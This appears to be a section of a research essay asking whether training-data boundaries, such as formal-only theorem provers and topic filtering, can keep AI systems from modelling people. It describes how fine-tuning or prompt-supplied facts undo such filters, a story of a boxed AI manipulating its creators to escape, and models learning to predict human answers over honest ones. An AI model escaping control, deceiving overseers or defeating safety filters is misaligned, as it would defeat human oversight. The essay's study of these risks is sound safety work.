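To avoid misleading readers, a training log would have to record the origin of each statement as well as its format. For the translation stage, a log could accurately list 80 million statements in Lean without showing that people posed the original problems and that a model trained on broad human text translated them into Lean.

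The leading provers of 2025 and 2026 generally have even looser boundaries. *The Landscape of Agentic Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) describes how Kimina-Prover mixes natural-language reasoning with pieces of Lean code, and how DeepSeek-Prover-V2 combines informal and formal reasoning. MerLean-Prover uses Claude Opus 4.7 without further training.

Figures for the last stage of training can make a system's training data look more limited than it is. *AI for Mathematics* (2026) notes that ABEL, another prover, used only 244 formal statements for reinforcement learning and performed about as well as the best systems of its time. That count excludes the data used in other stages of its training.

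| System | What shaped its weights | Main result | Pure theorem prover? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | games against itself | superhuman at Go, chess and shogi | no, it plays games |
| Minimo | its own conjectures and proofs | elementary theorems in three fields | yes |
| AlphaGeometry | 100 million machine-generated theorems | 25 of 30 olympiad geometry problems | yes |
| TacticToe | human-written formal proofs | about two-thirds of a standard library | no, people wrote the proofs |
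| AlphaProof | code, mathematical text, Mathlib, translated problems | silver-medal standard at the 2024 olympiad, with AlphaGeometry 2 | no |
| MerLean-Prover | the broad text behind Claude Opus 4.7 | all 12 problems of the 2025 Putnam competition | no |

The results come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the systems. Minimo and AlphaGeometry count as pure theorem provers because their networks learned only from formal mathematics generated by programs, and programs check their proofs. People chose the axioms, deduction rules and available constructions, so even these systems may reflect their designers' influence to some degree. TacticToe narrowly misses this definition, but a looser one that allowed training on human-written formal proofs would include it.

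### STEM AI

STEM AI is the best-known safety proposal built on limiting training data. As *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) describes it, developers would train a model purely on abstract problems in science and engineering as well as mathematics. They would also use transparency tools, which inspect a network's internal workings, to ensure that the model is not thinking about anything outside these subjects.

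STEM AI therefore combines a data boundary with a content boundary. The training data should give the model little reason or opportunity to learn about people, and inspection should reveal whether it has done so anyway. The hoped-for benefit, based on Kumar and Garrabrant's argument about human models, is that a model that knows little about people would be much less able to trick them. Hubinger does not specify whether the training problems would be machine-generated, like AlphaGeometry's theorems, or written by people.

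His assessment of its safety separates outer alignment from inner alignment. Outer alignment is whether people would be happy with a model that really pursued the training objective. Inner alignment is whether training produces a model that pursues that objective rather than another.

Hubinger expects STEM AI to fail at outer alignment. He thinks the best possible problem-solvers would probably have convergent instrumental goals, which are goals that help with almost any task, such as gaining resources, and that these would put them at odds with humans. A model could seek more computing power to solve equations even if it had learned nothing about human psychology. The system might still be safe overall if its developers prevented this kind of optimisation from arising in practice, and Hubinger thinks the absence of human models could make that significantly easier.

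The sandbox is not enough to secure inner alignment either. A model that considers only scientific problems could still design another model that considers things outside the sandbox. Hubinger writes that developers could try to prevent the model from searching for ways to achieve a goal of its own, or ensure that any such search is myopic, so that it judges each output by a fixed standard and ignores later consequences. He suggests that both would be easier if the system did not model humans, because modelling an agent may make a system more likely to become one.

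Hubinger also considered whether STEM AI could compete with less restricted systems. For training, the answer depends on how hard scientific problems are for machine learning compared with language or robotics. He pointed to significant progress in theorem proving and protein folding, but thought it unclear how far the methods would scale.

Restricting the training data could make the system much less useful. Hubinger argues that some purely scientific problems, such as nanotechnology and cures for major diseases, are valuable enough to make up for this. Solving them might even give the system's owners a large enough lead that they have time to make other kinds of AI safe.

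The main weakness Hubinger identifies is that STEM AI cannot help with alignment research, because that work requires thinking about people and what they want. It could speed up technology, including the technology for building more powerful AI, without improving anyone's ability to make that AI safe. He suggests that developers might use it to develop technologies that could help indirectly, such as whole-brain emulation (running a detailed copy of a brain on a computer), but he is unsure whether this would work. Emulating human brains also requires a great deal of data about them, which fits poorly with the purpose of the boundary.

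### Removing a topic from a language model's training data

Most capable systems start from a large, broad collection of human text, so developers who want a data boundary usually have to remove material from it. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this approach by trying to keep language models from learning facts related to biological weapons. They used harmless stand-ins for the most dangerous information, such as questions about virology and laboratory methods.

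They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 550 billion tokens. One model saw the full data. For the others, a program compared every document with a list of terms that a language model had extracted from 24,453 relevant papers. The stricter filter removed every document that contained at least two of those terms, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. In the weaker filter, a small classifier checked the flagged documents in the final training stage and restored some. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training.

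Testing whether the filtered models lacked this knowledge was difficult. On the standard multiple-choice test, a program that always picks the longest answer scores 46%, while random guessing among four options gives 25%. O'Brien and colleagues therefore removed questions that other models could answer from the answer choices alone. They also made a version in which the model rates each possible answer separately and cannot compare them. On that version, the filtered models scored at about chance. Their performance on unrelated subjects did not noticeably fall.

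The filtered models also resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller dataset. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, the filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as models protected only after training. Fine-tuning on unrelated Wikipedia text quickly undid the protections added after training but did not restore the knowledge missing from the filtered models.

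Supplying the missing facts in the prompt largely defeated the filter. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers. When they included the relevant abstract with each question, the filtered models answered well, because they could read and reason well enough to use facts they had not learned. The same would apply to a maths-only prover with web access. Circuit breaking, a protection that disrupts a model's internal processing of chosen topics, did stop models from using the abstracts. No combination of defences withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together.

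Filtering also works better on some targets than others. Removing toxic or harmful text from training data has not reliably made models harder to misuse. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering can suppress precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not general tendencies that a model can show without precise knowledge. Similarly, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says that filtering seems more effective against broad domains of knowledge than against narrower behaviours.

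### Stronger filters and their limits

Filtering out whole documents is crude because a model can learn from fragments. GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, was trained on English documents but picked up some basic French from short phrases in them. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, therefore removed individual tokens. They tested this on medicine, while trying to preserve the model's knowledge of the rest of biology.

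The strongest method replaced each medical token with a blank marker that the model was not trained to predict. The models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, and the effect grew with size. The largest model predicted medical text only about as well as a model trained on unfiltered data with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. Filtering whole documents instead reduced the equivalent computing power by a factor of about 30. On two medical exams, the filtered models scored close to chance.

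A simple classifier using the filtered models' internal activity could separate medical from non-medical text almost as well as one using an unfiltered model's, but it was much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. Rathi and Radford suggest that the models had learned to tell familiar tokens from unfamiliar ones. A model filtered in this way may lack knowledge of a subject but still recognise when it comes up.

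Some developers go beyond filtering and train against the unwanted knowledge. *DETER* (Glarou and Jaggi, 2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered text with steps that made medical knowledge harder to acquire. A 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as a model trained only on filtered text did. However, this method gives up the simple data boundary, because the unwanted subject now influences the weights, even though the purpose is to suppress it.

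The clearest evidence against relying on filtering comes from biology models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn to fill in missing parts of protein sequences. Performance on viral proteins fell, and larger models lost more relative to unfiltered models of the same size. But fine-tuning on the removed protein families restored performance, for at most about $80 of computing for the largest model. They estimate that undoing the *Deep Ignorance* filter would cost less than $100 if the attacker already had suitable data.

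That condition matters for dangerous biology, because good data are hard to get. O'Brien and colleagues note that the dataset and tests they used had cost more than $200,000 to make. But text about people is free and plentiful, so anyone able to retrain a model that lacks knowledge of people could easily find material.

Maiwald and colleagues also found that larger models can do better on a subject they have never seen. They tested how well models predicted the effects of mutations in viral proteins. As the models grew from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, those trained without viral proteins improved 36% as much as unfiltered models, although the estimate is uncertain, with a range of 13% to 60%. Viral and non-viral proteins follow some of the same rules, and a larger model can learn more of those rules from the remaining data. Removing every example of a subject therefore does not remove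 what a model can learn about it from related examples.

### Filtering out knowledge of people

No published experiment appears to have tried to filter knowledge of people in general out of a model's training data. The nearest work has different aims. Developers routinely remove private details. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, describes removing sensitive personal information from all of the model's pretraining data. This protects individuals, but the model can still learn how people think, argue and make mistakes.

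*Towards Evaluating AI Systems for Moral Status Using Self-Reports* (2023) comes somewhat closer. It suggests removing every document that contains words such as "consciousness" or "feel", so that a model's statements about its own experience would not simply repeat what people have written. But this would cover only one part of human psychology, and the paper acknowledges that a model might still describe consciousness indirectly.

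The results on biology and medicine are a poor guide to what filtering out information about people would achieve. Those subjects make up a limited share of the training data, so developers could remove them and still have enough left to train a capable model. But almost everything people write contains information about people, including novels that describe their motives, legal judgments that record their disputes, and textbooks written with readers' likely confusions in mind. Much of this knowledge also consists of general patterns, whereas filtering seems best at suppressing precise facts.

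Developers would also need a way to measure whether limiting the training data had worked. O'Brien and colleagues could use an existing, though flawed, test of biological knowledge. A test of a system's ability to model people would have to cover everything from predicting what someone will believe to finding an argument that will persuade them, and a system could fail the test while still having the ability.

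A strict enough filter would remove almost all ordinary text and leave mostly formal or machine-generated data, similar to the data Minimo and AlphaGeometry use from the start.

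## How information about people gets into data that is not about people

A filter could remove every sentence about people from a training set and still leave information about them, because people also make choices when they write about other subjects. Kumar and Garrabrant point out that even an abstract puzzle carries a little information about its designer, and more if the designer built it to encode a practical problem, such as planning a transit network. They also mention work by Shah and colleagues on using information about human preferences that is latent in the world.

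Some data carry much less of this information than others. Kumar and Garrabrant expect an AI trained in a virtual environment generated by a program to be much less likely to develop human models than one trained on human text and video. A library of formal mathematics falls somewhere between these two, because it isn't about people but people wrote all of it.

### One file from Mathlib

The main theorem in Mathlib's file on the infinitude of primes states that for every natural number n there is a prime p with n ≤ p. The proof takes p to be the smallest factor of n! + 1 other than 1. If p were smaller than n, it would divide both n! and n! + 1, so it would also divide 1, which is impossible. For n = 4, this gives 4! + 1 = 25 and p = 5.

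The truth of the theorem carries no information about people, because it follows from the axioms no matter who writes it down. Information about people can enter only where an author had a choice. Developers could remove that information by removing those choices one layer at a time.

**The author line.** The file opens with a notice that names its authors. Lean ignores comments, so deleting this one has no effect on any proof. It may not make the file anonymous, however, because the authors' habits can show elsewhere. If X is the author's identity, A the author line and B the rest of the file, then

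I(X;A,B) = I(X;B) + I(X;A|B)

Deleting the author line, A, removes only the last term, which is the information A adds to the rest of the file. With four equally likely authors, the author line carries 2 bits. If the style of the proofs already narrows the possibilities to two, deleting the line removes only 1 bit.

A comment above the theorem attributes it to Euclid and restates it in words. Comments like this show what the authors thought readers would need to know. Deleting them all also leaves every proof valid. The choice between the keywords `theorem` and `lemma` is a similar signal. *A Lean formalisation of the disproof of Ramaekers's conjecture* (2026) explains that the two mean the same thing to Lean, and that authors use them to show human readers which results are more important. Each use carries at most one bit of information about the author's judgement, and a script could remove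 that information by replacing one keyword with the other throughout.

The name `exists_infinite_primes` reflects how mathematicians think of the theorem, whose formal statement does not mention infinity. Some libraries give authors less freedom in naming. *Deep Generation of Coq Lemma Names Using Elaborated Terms* (2020) reports that names in MathComp, a library for the proof assistant Coq, tend to depend only on the statement, so they add little to it. Naming conventions can also drift over time, as *Lean Finder* (2025) notes, so a name may roughly indicate when somebody chose it.

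A script could replace every name with a number if it did so consistently. According to *LeanDojo* (2023), Lean works out what each name refers to before the kernel checks the proof, so the ordinary meaning of the words doesn't affect the check. The task would still be possible, but it would be harder because the prover would lose useful hints. A name such as `dvd_factorial` helps a network that needs a fact about divisibility and factorials, and *Lean Finder* counts more than 230,000 theorems in Mathlib that the network would have to search.

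Each result has to come after the results its proof uses, but authors can otherwise choose the order. Ten results that do not depend on one another have 10! = 3,628,800 possible orders, so their order can carry up to about 21.8 bits. Some of that information may reflect which results the authors found simplest or would teach first. Sorting the results by a fixed rule would remove this information without affecting the proofs.

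The factorial argument is only one way to prove the theorem. Lean would also accept a proof that uses Fermat numbers, for example. *Alchemy* (2024) compares Lean's tactics to the instructions that authors give readers in handwritten proofs, such as to apply an earlier lemma or use induction. Developers could delete the human proofs and make the prover find its own, as AlphaProof does for its translated problems, but this takes far more computing power.

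**The choice of theorems.** Even with names, proofs and order removed, a list of theorems still shows what people thought worth proving. Suppose a program generated a million true statements and people kept 1,000 of them. Their selection could carry up to about 11,400 bits of information, because there are so many ways to choose 1,000 statements from a million. Much of this information would be about mathematics rather than people, since a lemma that shortens many other proofs is useful to anyone. But some of it would reflect human interests, such as a fascination with primes that goes back to ancient Greece.

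Developers cannot remove this last layer without changing the task. They could have a program choose the theorems, as AlphaGeometry's developers did, but the prover would then practise on many statements that nobody cares about. People would still have chosen the axioms and definitions, and users would still give the prover the problems that interest them.

### Estimating players' skill from their moves

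The layers of a Lean file show where information about people could be, but not whether a network would learn it. The clearest experiment on this question used chess. A list of moves doesn't mention people, but the moves depend on who is playing.

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small language models, with 25 million and 50 million parameters, on 16 million human games from the website Lichess. The models started with random weights, received no information about the rules and learned only to predict the next character in records such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3". After training, the larger model made legal moves 99.8% of the time and scored 64% against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish.

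The models' input did not include the players' ratings. Karvonen used the ratings afterwards to train a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes a network's internal activity as its input. His first probe estimated White's rating with an average error of 150 points. Even a probe on an untrained network had an average error of only 215 points, because most players had ratings between 1550 and 1900 and a guess near the middle was rarely far off.

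He therefore trained a probe to separate players rated below 1550 from those rated above 2050. It was correct 90.5% of the time with the larger trained model and 69.3% with an untrained network of the same size. Because a probe can detect some signs of skill in the moves even when the network is untrained, the evidence that the model had learned to estimate skill is the difference of 21 percentage points.

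A probe can find information that a model does not use, so Karvonen tested whether the skill estimate affected play. He averaged the model's internal activity over 2,000 high-skill games and 2,000 low-skill games, and took the difference. Subtracting this difference from the larger model's activity cut its score against Stockfish from 69.6% to 11.9%. Adding it had little effect in ordinary games, but in games that began with 20 random moves it raised the score from 16.7% to 43.2%. The probe classified 99.4% of games with random openings as low-skill. Karvonen suggests that the model was continuing these games as weak players would, and that adding the difference restored some of its ability.

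An estimate of skill improves the model's predictions because strong and weak players play differently from the same position. A prover trained to imitate the proof steps in Mathlib also has to predict what people did, so it could plausibly learn something similar about their habits. AlphaZero trained only against itself, so it could not have learned about human players in this way.

Later work does not settle how general the effect is. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (2024) describes Allie, another model of human games, which receives both players' ratings as input. This makes Allie better suited to imitating players of a chosen strength, but it means Allie can't be used to test whether a model would infer the ratings from the games.

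### Assembling a fact from scattered hints

Signs of skill appear throughout a chess game. Each example may contain only slight evidence of other facts, so a learner has to combine many examples to recover them. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether language models could do this, because developers who censor a dangerous fact may leave indirect evidence of it elsewhere in the training data.

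Treutlein and colleagues chose five well-known cities and gave each a code such as "City 50337". They fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to predict the distances and directions between the coded cities and others. One example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. All the other cities were at least 2,000 km away, so that no single distance would reveal a coded city's identity, and the researchers added noise to the measurements. Each model trained on 25,225 examples, none of which gave a coded city's real name.

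When Treutlein and colleagues later asked which city a code stood for, the models gave the right name 56% of the time. The models also assigned an average probability of 57% to the correct local food when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. They answered without writing out any reasoning. GPT-3.5 essentially failed at the task when it received up to 200 of the examples in its prompt instead of being fine-tuned.

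A second task used biased coins. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish, with 90% confidence, a coin that lands heads 70% of the time from one that lands heads 80% of the time. After the models were fine-tuned on individual flips, the probabilities they gave for each bias were enough to identify the right coin for 22 of 24 GPT-3.5 models and all eight GPT-4 models.

The results were unreliable, especially for more complex hidden facts. Treutlein and colleagues thought 2024 models were unlikely to be able to do this in safety-relevant situations, where the reasoning would be much harder. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and current models are far more capable than either. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) also describes earlier studies in which models learned more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones when other training data agreed with the reliable sources. A source's reliability,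 like a chess player's rating, is a fact about where the data came from.

Earlier training helped these models a great deal. GPT-3.5's training data already included text about Paris and its distance from other cities, so the model only had to connect the code to that information. A text-trained model whose developers have filtered out one topic has the same advantage, because it can use the rest of its training to interpret any remaining hints. A pure theorem prover would lack this background. It might learn that certain kinds of proof tend to continue in certain ways, but nothing in its training would connect this pattern with authors or any other people.

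### Traits that pass through lists of numbers

AI models also leave traces in the data they produce, and these can be invisible to anyone who reads the data. Alex Cloud and colleagues reported this effect in 2025 as "subliminal learning". Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, describe the procedure:

1. Researchers tell a "teacher" model that it loves cats, then ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
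2. They discard every reply that contains anything except correctly formatted numbers.
3. They fine-tune a "student" model on the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
4. They ask the student about its favourite animal.

The student often answers that it likes cats. Cloud and colleagues found that this mostly requires the teacher and student to start from the same model. According to their theory, as summarised by Tang, Anand and Paulo in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026), if the two begin with the same weights, training the student to match the teacher's outputs moves its weights in the teacher's direction, which makes it more like the teacher in other respects too. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) offers a compatible explanation, that the internal pattern producing a trait is partly specific to each model, so its effects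 on unrelated data are less useful for training a different model.

Tang and colleagues found that the effect can occur without a shared starting model, but is much weaker. They used small models from two families, Pythia and OLMo, and compared each student with control students that had learned from an unbiased teacher's numbers. The table shows how often a student's preference exceeded that of every control, and the median increase in the probability of naming the chosen animal in those cases.

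| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median increase in those runs |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order of training data | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order of training data | 19% | 0.8 points |
| One Pythia model and one OLMo model | 14% | 2.5 points |

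For Pythia, the strongest transfer between different models often came after training long enough to damage the student's general language ability, so these figures may overstate how much transfer would occur in practice.

Larger models show a similar gap. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes two student models trained on the same million number sequences from a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The student that started from the same Qwen model named cats in 57–80% of its answers. The Llama student named them in a few percent of its answers, up from none in 1,000 before training. Each setting had only one run, but repeated runs on a smaller dataset showed the same gap.

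Skills can transfer too. In *Beyond Owls* (2026), a teacher model that was good at counting letters wrote answers to unrelated instructions, and student models were trained on those answers. In the best setup, a student with the same starting model as the teacher reached 59.8% accuracy at letter counting, while a control student trained on an ordinary teacher's answers reached 26.6%. A student from a different model family scored 9.5%, about the same as its control.

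Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief and colleagues found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, a common shortcut that trains only a small add-on to them. Tang and colleagues did obtain the effect when training all the weights, but in a much smaller model. Nief and colleagues also found that the effect depended heavily on the prompt. In one setup, a student named wolves in 8.9% of answers before training. After training, it named them in 50.4% of answers when the test used the same introductory instructions as training, and in 12.9% when the test omitted them.

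The frequencies of numbers that are harmless on their own can carry much of the teacher's preference. Tang and colleagues recorded how often each number came first in the teacher's replies, then made new lists by drawing numbers at random with those frequencies. The lists preserved 40–92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5–36% in OLMo models.

These experiments transferred the traits of AI models through numbers and ordinary text, so they are only indirect evidence about how human traits might pass through formal proofs. They are most relevant to provers that learn from the output of a model trained on text. Gemini helped produce AlphaProof's formal statements, and checking that each statement is valid Lean would not reveal a statistical trace of Gemini's other tendencies. Any transfer would probably be weak, because AlphaProof's network is not a copy of Gemini. Minimo avoids this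 risk because it learns only from its own output.

### How much a stronger reasoner could infer

Experiments on existing models cannot establish an upper limit on what a more capable system might infer. Yudkowsky's *That Alien Message* (2008) uses a short story to argue that the limit is very high. In the story, the average human IQ is 140, and stars begin to brighten or dim, one per second, in what appears to be a binary message. After about a month and a half, people have received 4,194,304 bits.

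They spend years studying the message and conclude that it may be a picture of a world with five spatial dimensions. More pictures arrive at ten-year intervals, from which they infer that world's laws of motion. Much later, they see creatures signing with tentacles, apparently trying to teach them a word. By then, people have worked out that the creatures are not very bright and that their own universe is probably a simulation on one of the creatures' computers. They study the creatures' psychology, persuade them to provide internet access, and secretly begin building machines in the creatures' world. The people in the story represent an AI in a sealed box dealing with us, the creatures.

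Yudkowsky claims that a superintelligence watching through a webcam would have thought of general relativity as a possible explanation by the third frame of a falling apple. He accepts that there are limits to what can be inferred from data. On average, one bit cannot eliminate more than half of the remaining probability, and a bit uncorrelated with a fact provides no information about it. But these limits still allow a lot of inference, since twenty ideal bits are enough to pick out one possibility from about a million, and an ordinary photograph contains millions of bits.

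The limits come from Solomonoff induction, an idealised method that considers every hypothesis a computer could express, gives simpler ones more weight, and updates those weights on the data. It would need infinite computing power. Yudkowsky himself would bet that no superintelligence will come remotely close to using its data that efficiently, though not at extreme odds.

The blogger titotal, who has a PhD in computational physics, replied in 2023 that many different worlds would produce the same few frames. An apple that accelerates downwards might be attracted to a huge mass outside the picture, but it might also be on an accelerating spaceship, or the ground might pull on every object with a constant force. The last two explanations are simpler for an observer who has never seen a planet. Two falling apples would even seem to be evidence against Newton's theory, because they fall side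 by side without visibly moving towards each other. If each weighs 100 grams and they are half a metre apart, their attraction would move each one only about a billionth of a metre in ten seconds, and even a slight breeze would hide the effect.

More frames would help little, because after the first few they mostly repeat the same information. Physicists separated these explanations with experiments that isolated one variable at a time, such as Henry Cavendish's measurement of the attraction between metal balls in a sealed enclosure. The article includes pictures of an apple and some grass for readers to study. At the end, titotal reveals that both were generated by software that contained neither Newton's theory of gravity nor Einstein's.

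Yudkowsky and titotal are partly arguing about different claims. Yudkowsky wrote only that the system would be considering relativity, perhaps behind Newton's theory. titotal takes him to mean that the system would think relativity fairly likely, and the reply is convincing against that stronger claim. The reply is less reassuring about real systems, as titotal acknowledges, because they will have far more than a few frames to learn from.

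Mathlib also contains far more than a few frames, with hundreds of thousands of results that people chose to include. But titotal's main point still applies. If two kinds of mathematician, x₁ and x₂, would have been equally likely to write a library D, so that P(D|x₁) = P(D|x₂), then even an unlimited reasoner could not use D to tell which kind had written it. Mathlib might show that its authors like short lemmas or find some arguments more natural than others. It is much harder to see how the library could show which threats would frighten them, because authors with different fears could have written the same proofs.

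### What data imply and what a learner can extract

Mutual information measures what a reasoner with unlimited computing power could infer. This makes it suitable for guarantees, but it can greatly overstate what a real system will learn. Suppose someone encrypts a long diary with a 128-bit key. An unlimited reasoner could try all 2¹²⁸ keys and keep the one that produces readable text. The encrypted file therefore contains almost all the information in the diary, but any feasible learner without the key would find only noise.

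*From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) proposes a measure of what a learner with limited computing power can extract from a dataset. A dataset can be described by giving a model of its patterns and then listing whatever the model fails to predict. The dataset's "epiplexity" is the amount of information in the model that makes this total description shortest, among the models the learner has enough computing power to use. Everything else in the data is effectively random to this learner. The measure counts all patterns equally, so a high value does not mean that any of them concern people.

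A data boundary gives a permanent guarantee if the training data contain no information about people. If they contain information that current systems are too weak to extract, the guarantee may fail when a stronger system trains on the same data. Treutlein and colleagues saw a small example of this when GPT-4 recovered hidden facts more successfully than GPT-3.5 did from the same examples. The data can also change. *Alchemy* put Mathlib at over 110,000 theorems in 2024, less than half the number *Lean Finder* reported a year later.

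### Relying on hidden facts

In 2021, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano considered whether hiding information about people could help developers train an AI to answer questions honestly. He worried that the AI might instead learn to predict what a person would say. Those predictions would earn the same reward in training but would be wrong whenever the person was mistaken. Predicting people's answers might be harder for an AI that knew very little about people, which would make honesty the easier policy to learn.

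Christiano thought some leakage was inevitable in practice. Things people have made contain clues about how they reason and which concepts come naturally to them, and an AI could use those clues to predict their answers. He also described a related failure that hiding information would not prevent. An AI might learn to translate its own picture of the world into the human one, then answer from that, including its mistakes. Training the AI to answer questions would already give it enough information to work out the human picture.

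Christiano also objected more generally that this approach resembles security through obscurity, which means protecting a system by keeping its workings secret. The facts that developers need to hide stay the same, while the systems that might discover them become more capable. Cryptographers usually assume that an attacker knows the method and lacks only a secret key, or the computing power to do without one. Christiano saw more promise in involving other AI systems in training, which might make the process too complex for the AI to predict. Developers could increase that complexity as the AI improved.

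The objection applies more strongly to a library like Mathlib than to machine-generated theorems. The size of the program that generates the theorems still limits how much information about people the data can contain, however capable the learner is. That limit alone is not very reassuring, since a one-megabyte program could hold nearly twice as many bits as the message in Yudkowsky's story. The stronger reason for confidence is that most of the code would concern geometry or logic, and people with very different psychologies could have written it.

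Christiano saw some value in hiding information. He granted that an AI with no information about people could not reuse a model of them to answer questions, so this particular worry would disappear. The specific arguments he had recently given that the problem was hard would also no longer apply. He thought a moderate amount of leakage might be harmless, but he would be quite uncomfortable relying on that. He strongly preferred methods that would work even if the AI understood people well, but he could imagine reconsidering hiding information if the alternatives failed.

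## Does a pure theorem prover have any incentive to model people?

The case for a pure theorem prover as a safe design often rests on a short argument:

1. The prover's reward depends only on the statement and the proof.
2. Its training data contain nothing about people.
3. Information about people therefore cannot increase its reward.
4. Training therefore gives it no human model.

The training data usually contain some trace of people, if only in the choice of theorems. But even data without any such trace would not show that information about people is useless to the prover. Training data determine what a prover can learn, and it could still benefit from information it has no way to get. Whether information about people would help depends on how the prover is rewarded and how much searching it can do.

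### Gain as value of information

In *Agent Incentives*, Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021) study such questions with causal influence diagrams. These are graphs with nodes for an agent's decision, the utility it maximises, and other relevant variables. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first can affect the second. An arrow from a variable to the decision means that the agent observes that variable before deciding.

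A policy, π, is a rule for choosing the decision from the observations. The best score an agent can expect is the highest expected utility that any policy achieves, max_π E_π[U]. A variable X has value of information if observing it raises that best score:

VoI(X) = best expected score with X observed − best expected score without it

When X is information about people, this difference is how much the prover gains from having it. An earlier paper on the same method, *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams. Part I* (2019), called a positive value of information an "observation incentive".

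A diagram with four nodes is enough to represent a pure theorem prover. Let H be the habits of the person who sets the problems, T the statement, D the proof that the prover outputs, and U its reward. The arrows are H → T, T → D, T → U and D → U. No arrow runs directly from H to U, because the checker's verdict depends only on the statement and the proof.

Everitt and colleagues prove that the graph alone is enough to test whether H could have value. The test adds an arrow from H to D, as if the prover could observe the setter's habits. It then holds T and D fixed and looks for any path that still connects H to U. Fixing a variable blocks every path through it, unless two arrows on the path both point into that variable, in which case fixing it opens the path. The results are:

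- T blocks H → T → U and H → T → D → U.
- D blocks H → D → U.
- Two arrows meet at D in H → D ← T → U, so D leaves this path open, but T blocks it.

No open path remains, so knowing the setter's habits has no value. Less formally, the best policy already gives every provable statement its best proof, and knowing who set the problem cannot improve on that. The argument holds even though the data contains traces of people, since the statements reflect the setter's habits.

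The argument fails for real systems because it assumes the best policy. A hard theorem has too many candidate proofs for any prover to search them all. To represent a limited prover, we can replace the arrow T → D with T → F → D, where F is whatever the prover can work out about the statement in the time it has. The prover no longer observes everything relevant about T, so the test no longer holds T fixed. This opens the path H → T → U, so knowing the setter's habits may help the prover.

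The diagram cannot establish that a pure theorem prover has an incentive to model people. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) point out in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that an arrow shows only that one variable can depend on another, so a diagram can rule out an instrumental goal but cannot prove that one exists. A diagram also cannot measure the strength of an incentive, because that requires numbers.

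### An example with problem-setters

In an invented example, exactly one of ten proof strategies solves each problem. The prover can't tell which one from the problem statement, and it has time to try only three. Ten people each write the same number of problems. The strategies are arranged in a circle, and each person's problems need one of four neighbouring strategies, all four equally often. Each person's group of four starts at a different point on the circle.

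Over all the problems, each strategy is the right one 10% of the time, so a prover that does not know the setter succeeds in 30% of cases. If it knows the setter, it can try three of that person's four strategies and succeed in 75%. Information about the setter is worth 45 percentage points. The gain changes with the time available:

| Strategies the prover can try | Success without knowing the setter | Success knowing the setter | Gain |
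|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 25% | 15 points |
| 3 | 30% | 75% | 45 points |
| 4 | 40% | 100% | 60 points |
| 7 | 70% | 100% | 30 points |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |

A prover with enough time to try every strategy gains nothing from knowing the setter, as the diagram for an unlimited prover implies. But a prover that can try four strategies gains more from this knowledge than one that can try only one, so extra computing power may at first make information about people more useful. On hard problems, real provers are far from being able to try everything. Ten options at each of 20 steps already give 10²⁰ sequences.

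Even with unlimited search, knowing the setter can still increase the prover's reward if the reward also depends on speed. The prover needs an average of 5.5 attempts to find the right strategy without knowing the setter, and 2.5 when it does. If each attempt slightly reduces the reward, knowing the setter avoids three of these reductions per problem on average.

The prover could also get much of this benefit without being told who set each problem. Suppose problems arrive in batches, each from a single setter, and the prover has learned from earlier batches which strategies tend to occur together. Solving one problem in a new batch reveals one of the setter's four strategies. If the prover tries that strategy and its two neighbours on the next problem, it succeeds 62.5% of the time, compared with 30% on the first problem. Developers could prevent this by shuffling the problems and clearing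 the prover's memory between them, provided the problem statements contain no clues about the setter.

### A human model or a fact about problems

The variable that tracks the setter meets the broad definition of a human model, since it carries information about how particular people choose. If it identifies one of ten equally likely setters, it holds log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits of information. But it hardly seems like knowledge of people in the usual sense, because the prover would learn the same variable and gain as much from it if ten simple programs with the same preferences replaced the setters.

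In the question session after Shah and Garrabrant's 2021 conversation, Donald Hobson suggested a finer standard, closer to mutual information conditional on physics and other background facts about the universe. For a prover, the background would be mathematics. Knowing that a particular problem setter likes induction would count towards a human model, because mathematics does not determine anyone's taste, but knowing that induction often works on statements about natural numbers would not, because that follows from the mathematics.

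By this standard, the prover in the example has a human model, but a very limited one. The prover could not use it to predict what would frighten or persuade a setter. The closest the model comes to representing a human weakness is the list of six strategies that each setter never uses.

The model could become richer if the setters responded to the prover. If a setter watched which strategies the prover tried and then wrote problems that needed a different one, the prover would benefit from predicting what the setter expected it to do. This is much closer to the kind of modelling that worries Kumar and Garrabrant. The prover would benefit similarly if a program made problems hard in the same way, so it might learn to outguess opponents in general without any person being involved. Minimo already has a mild form of this arrangement, since its network proposes conjectures that are difficult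 for its own prover, although the proposer and the prover share that network.

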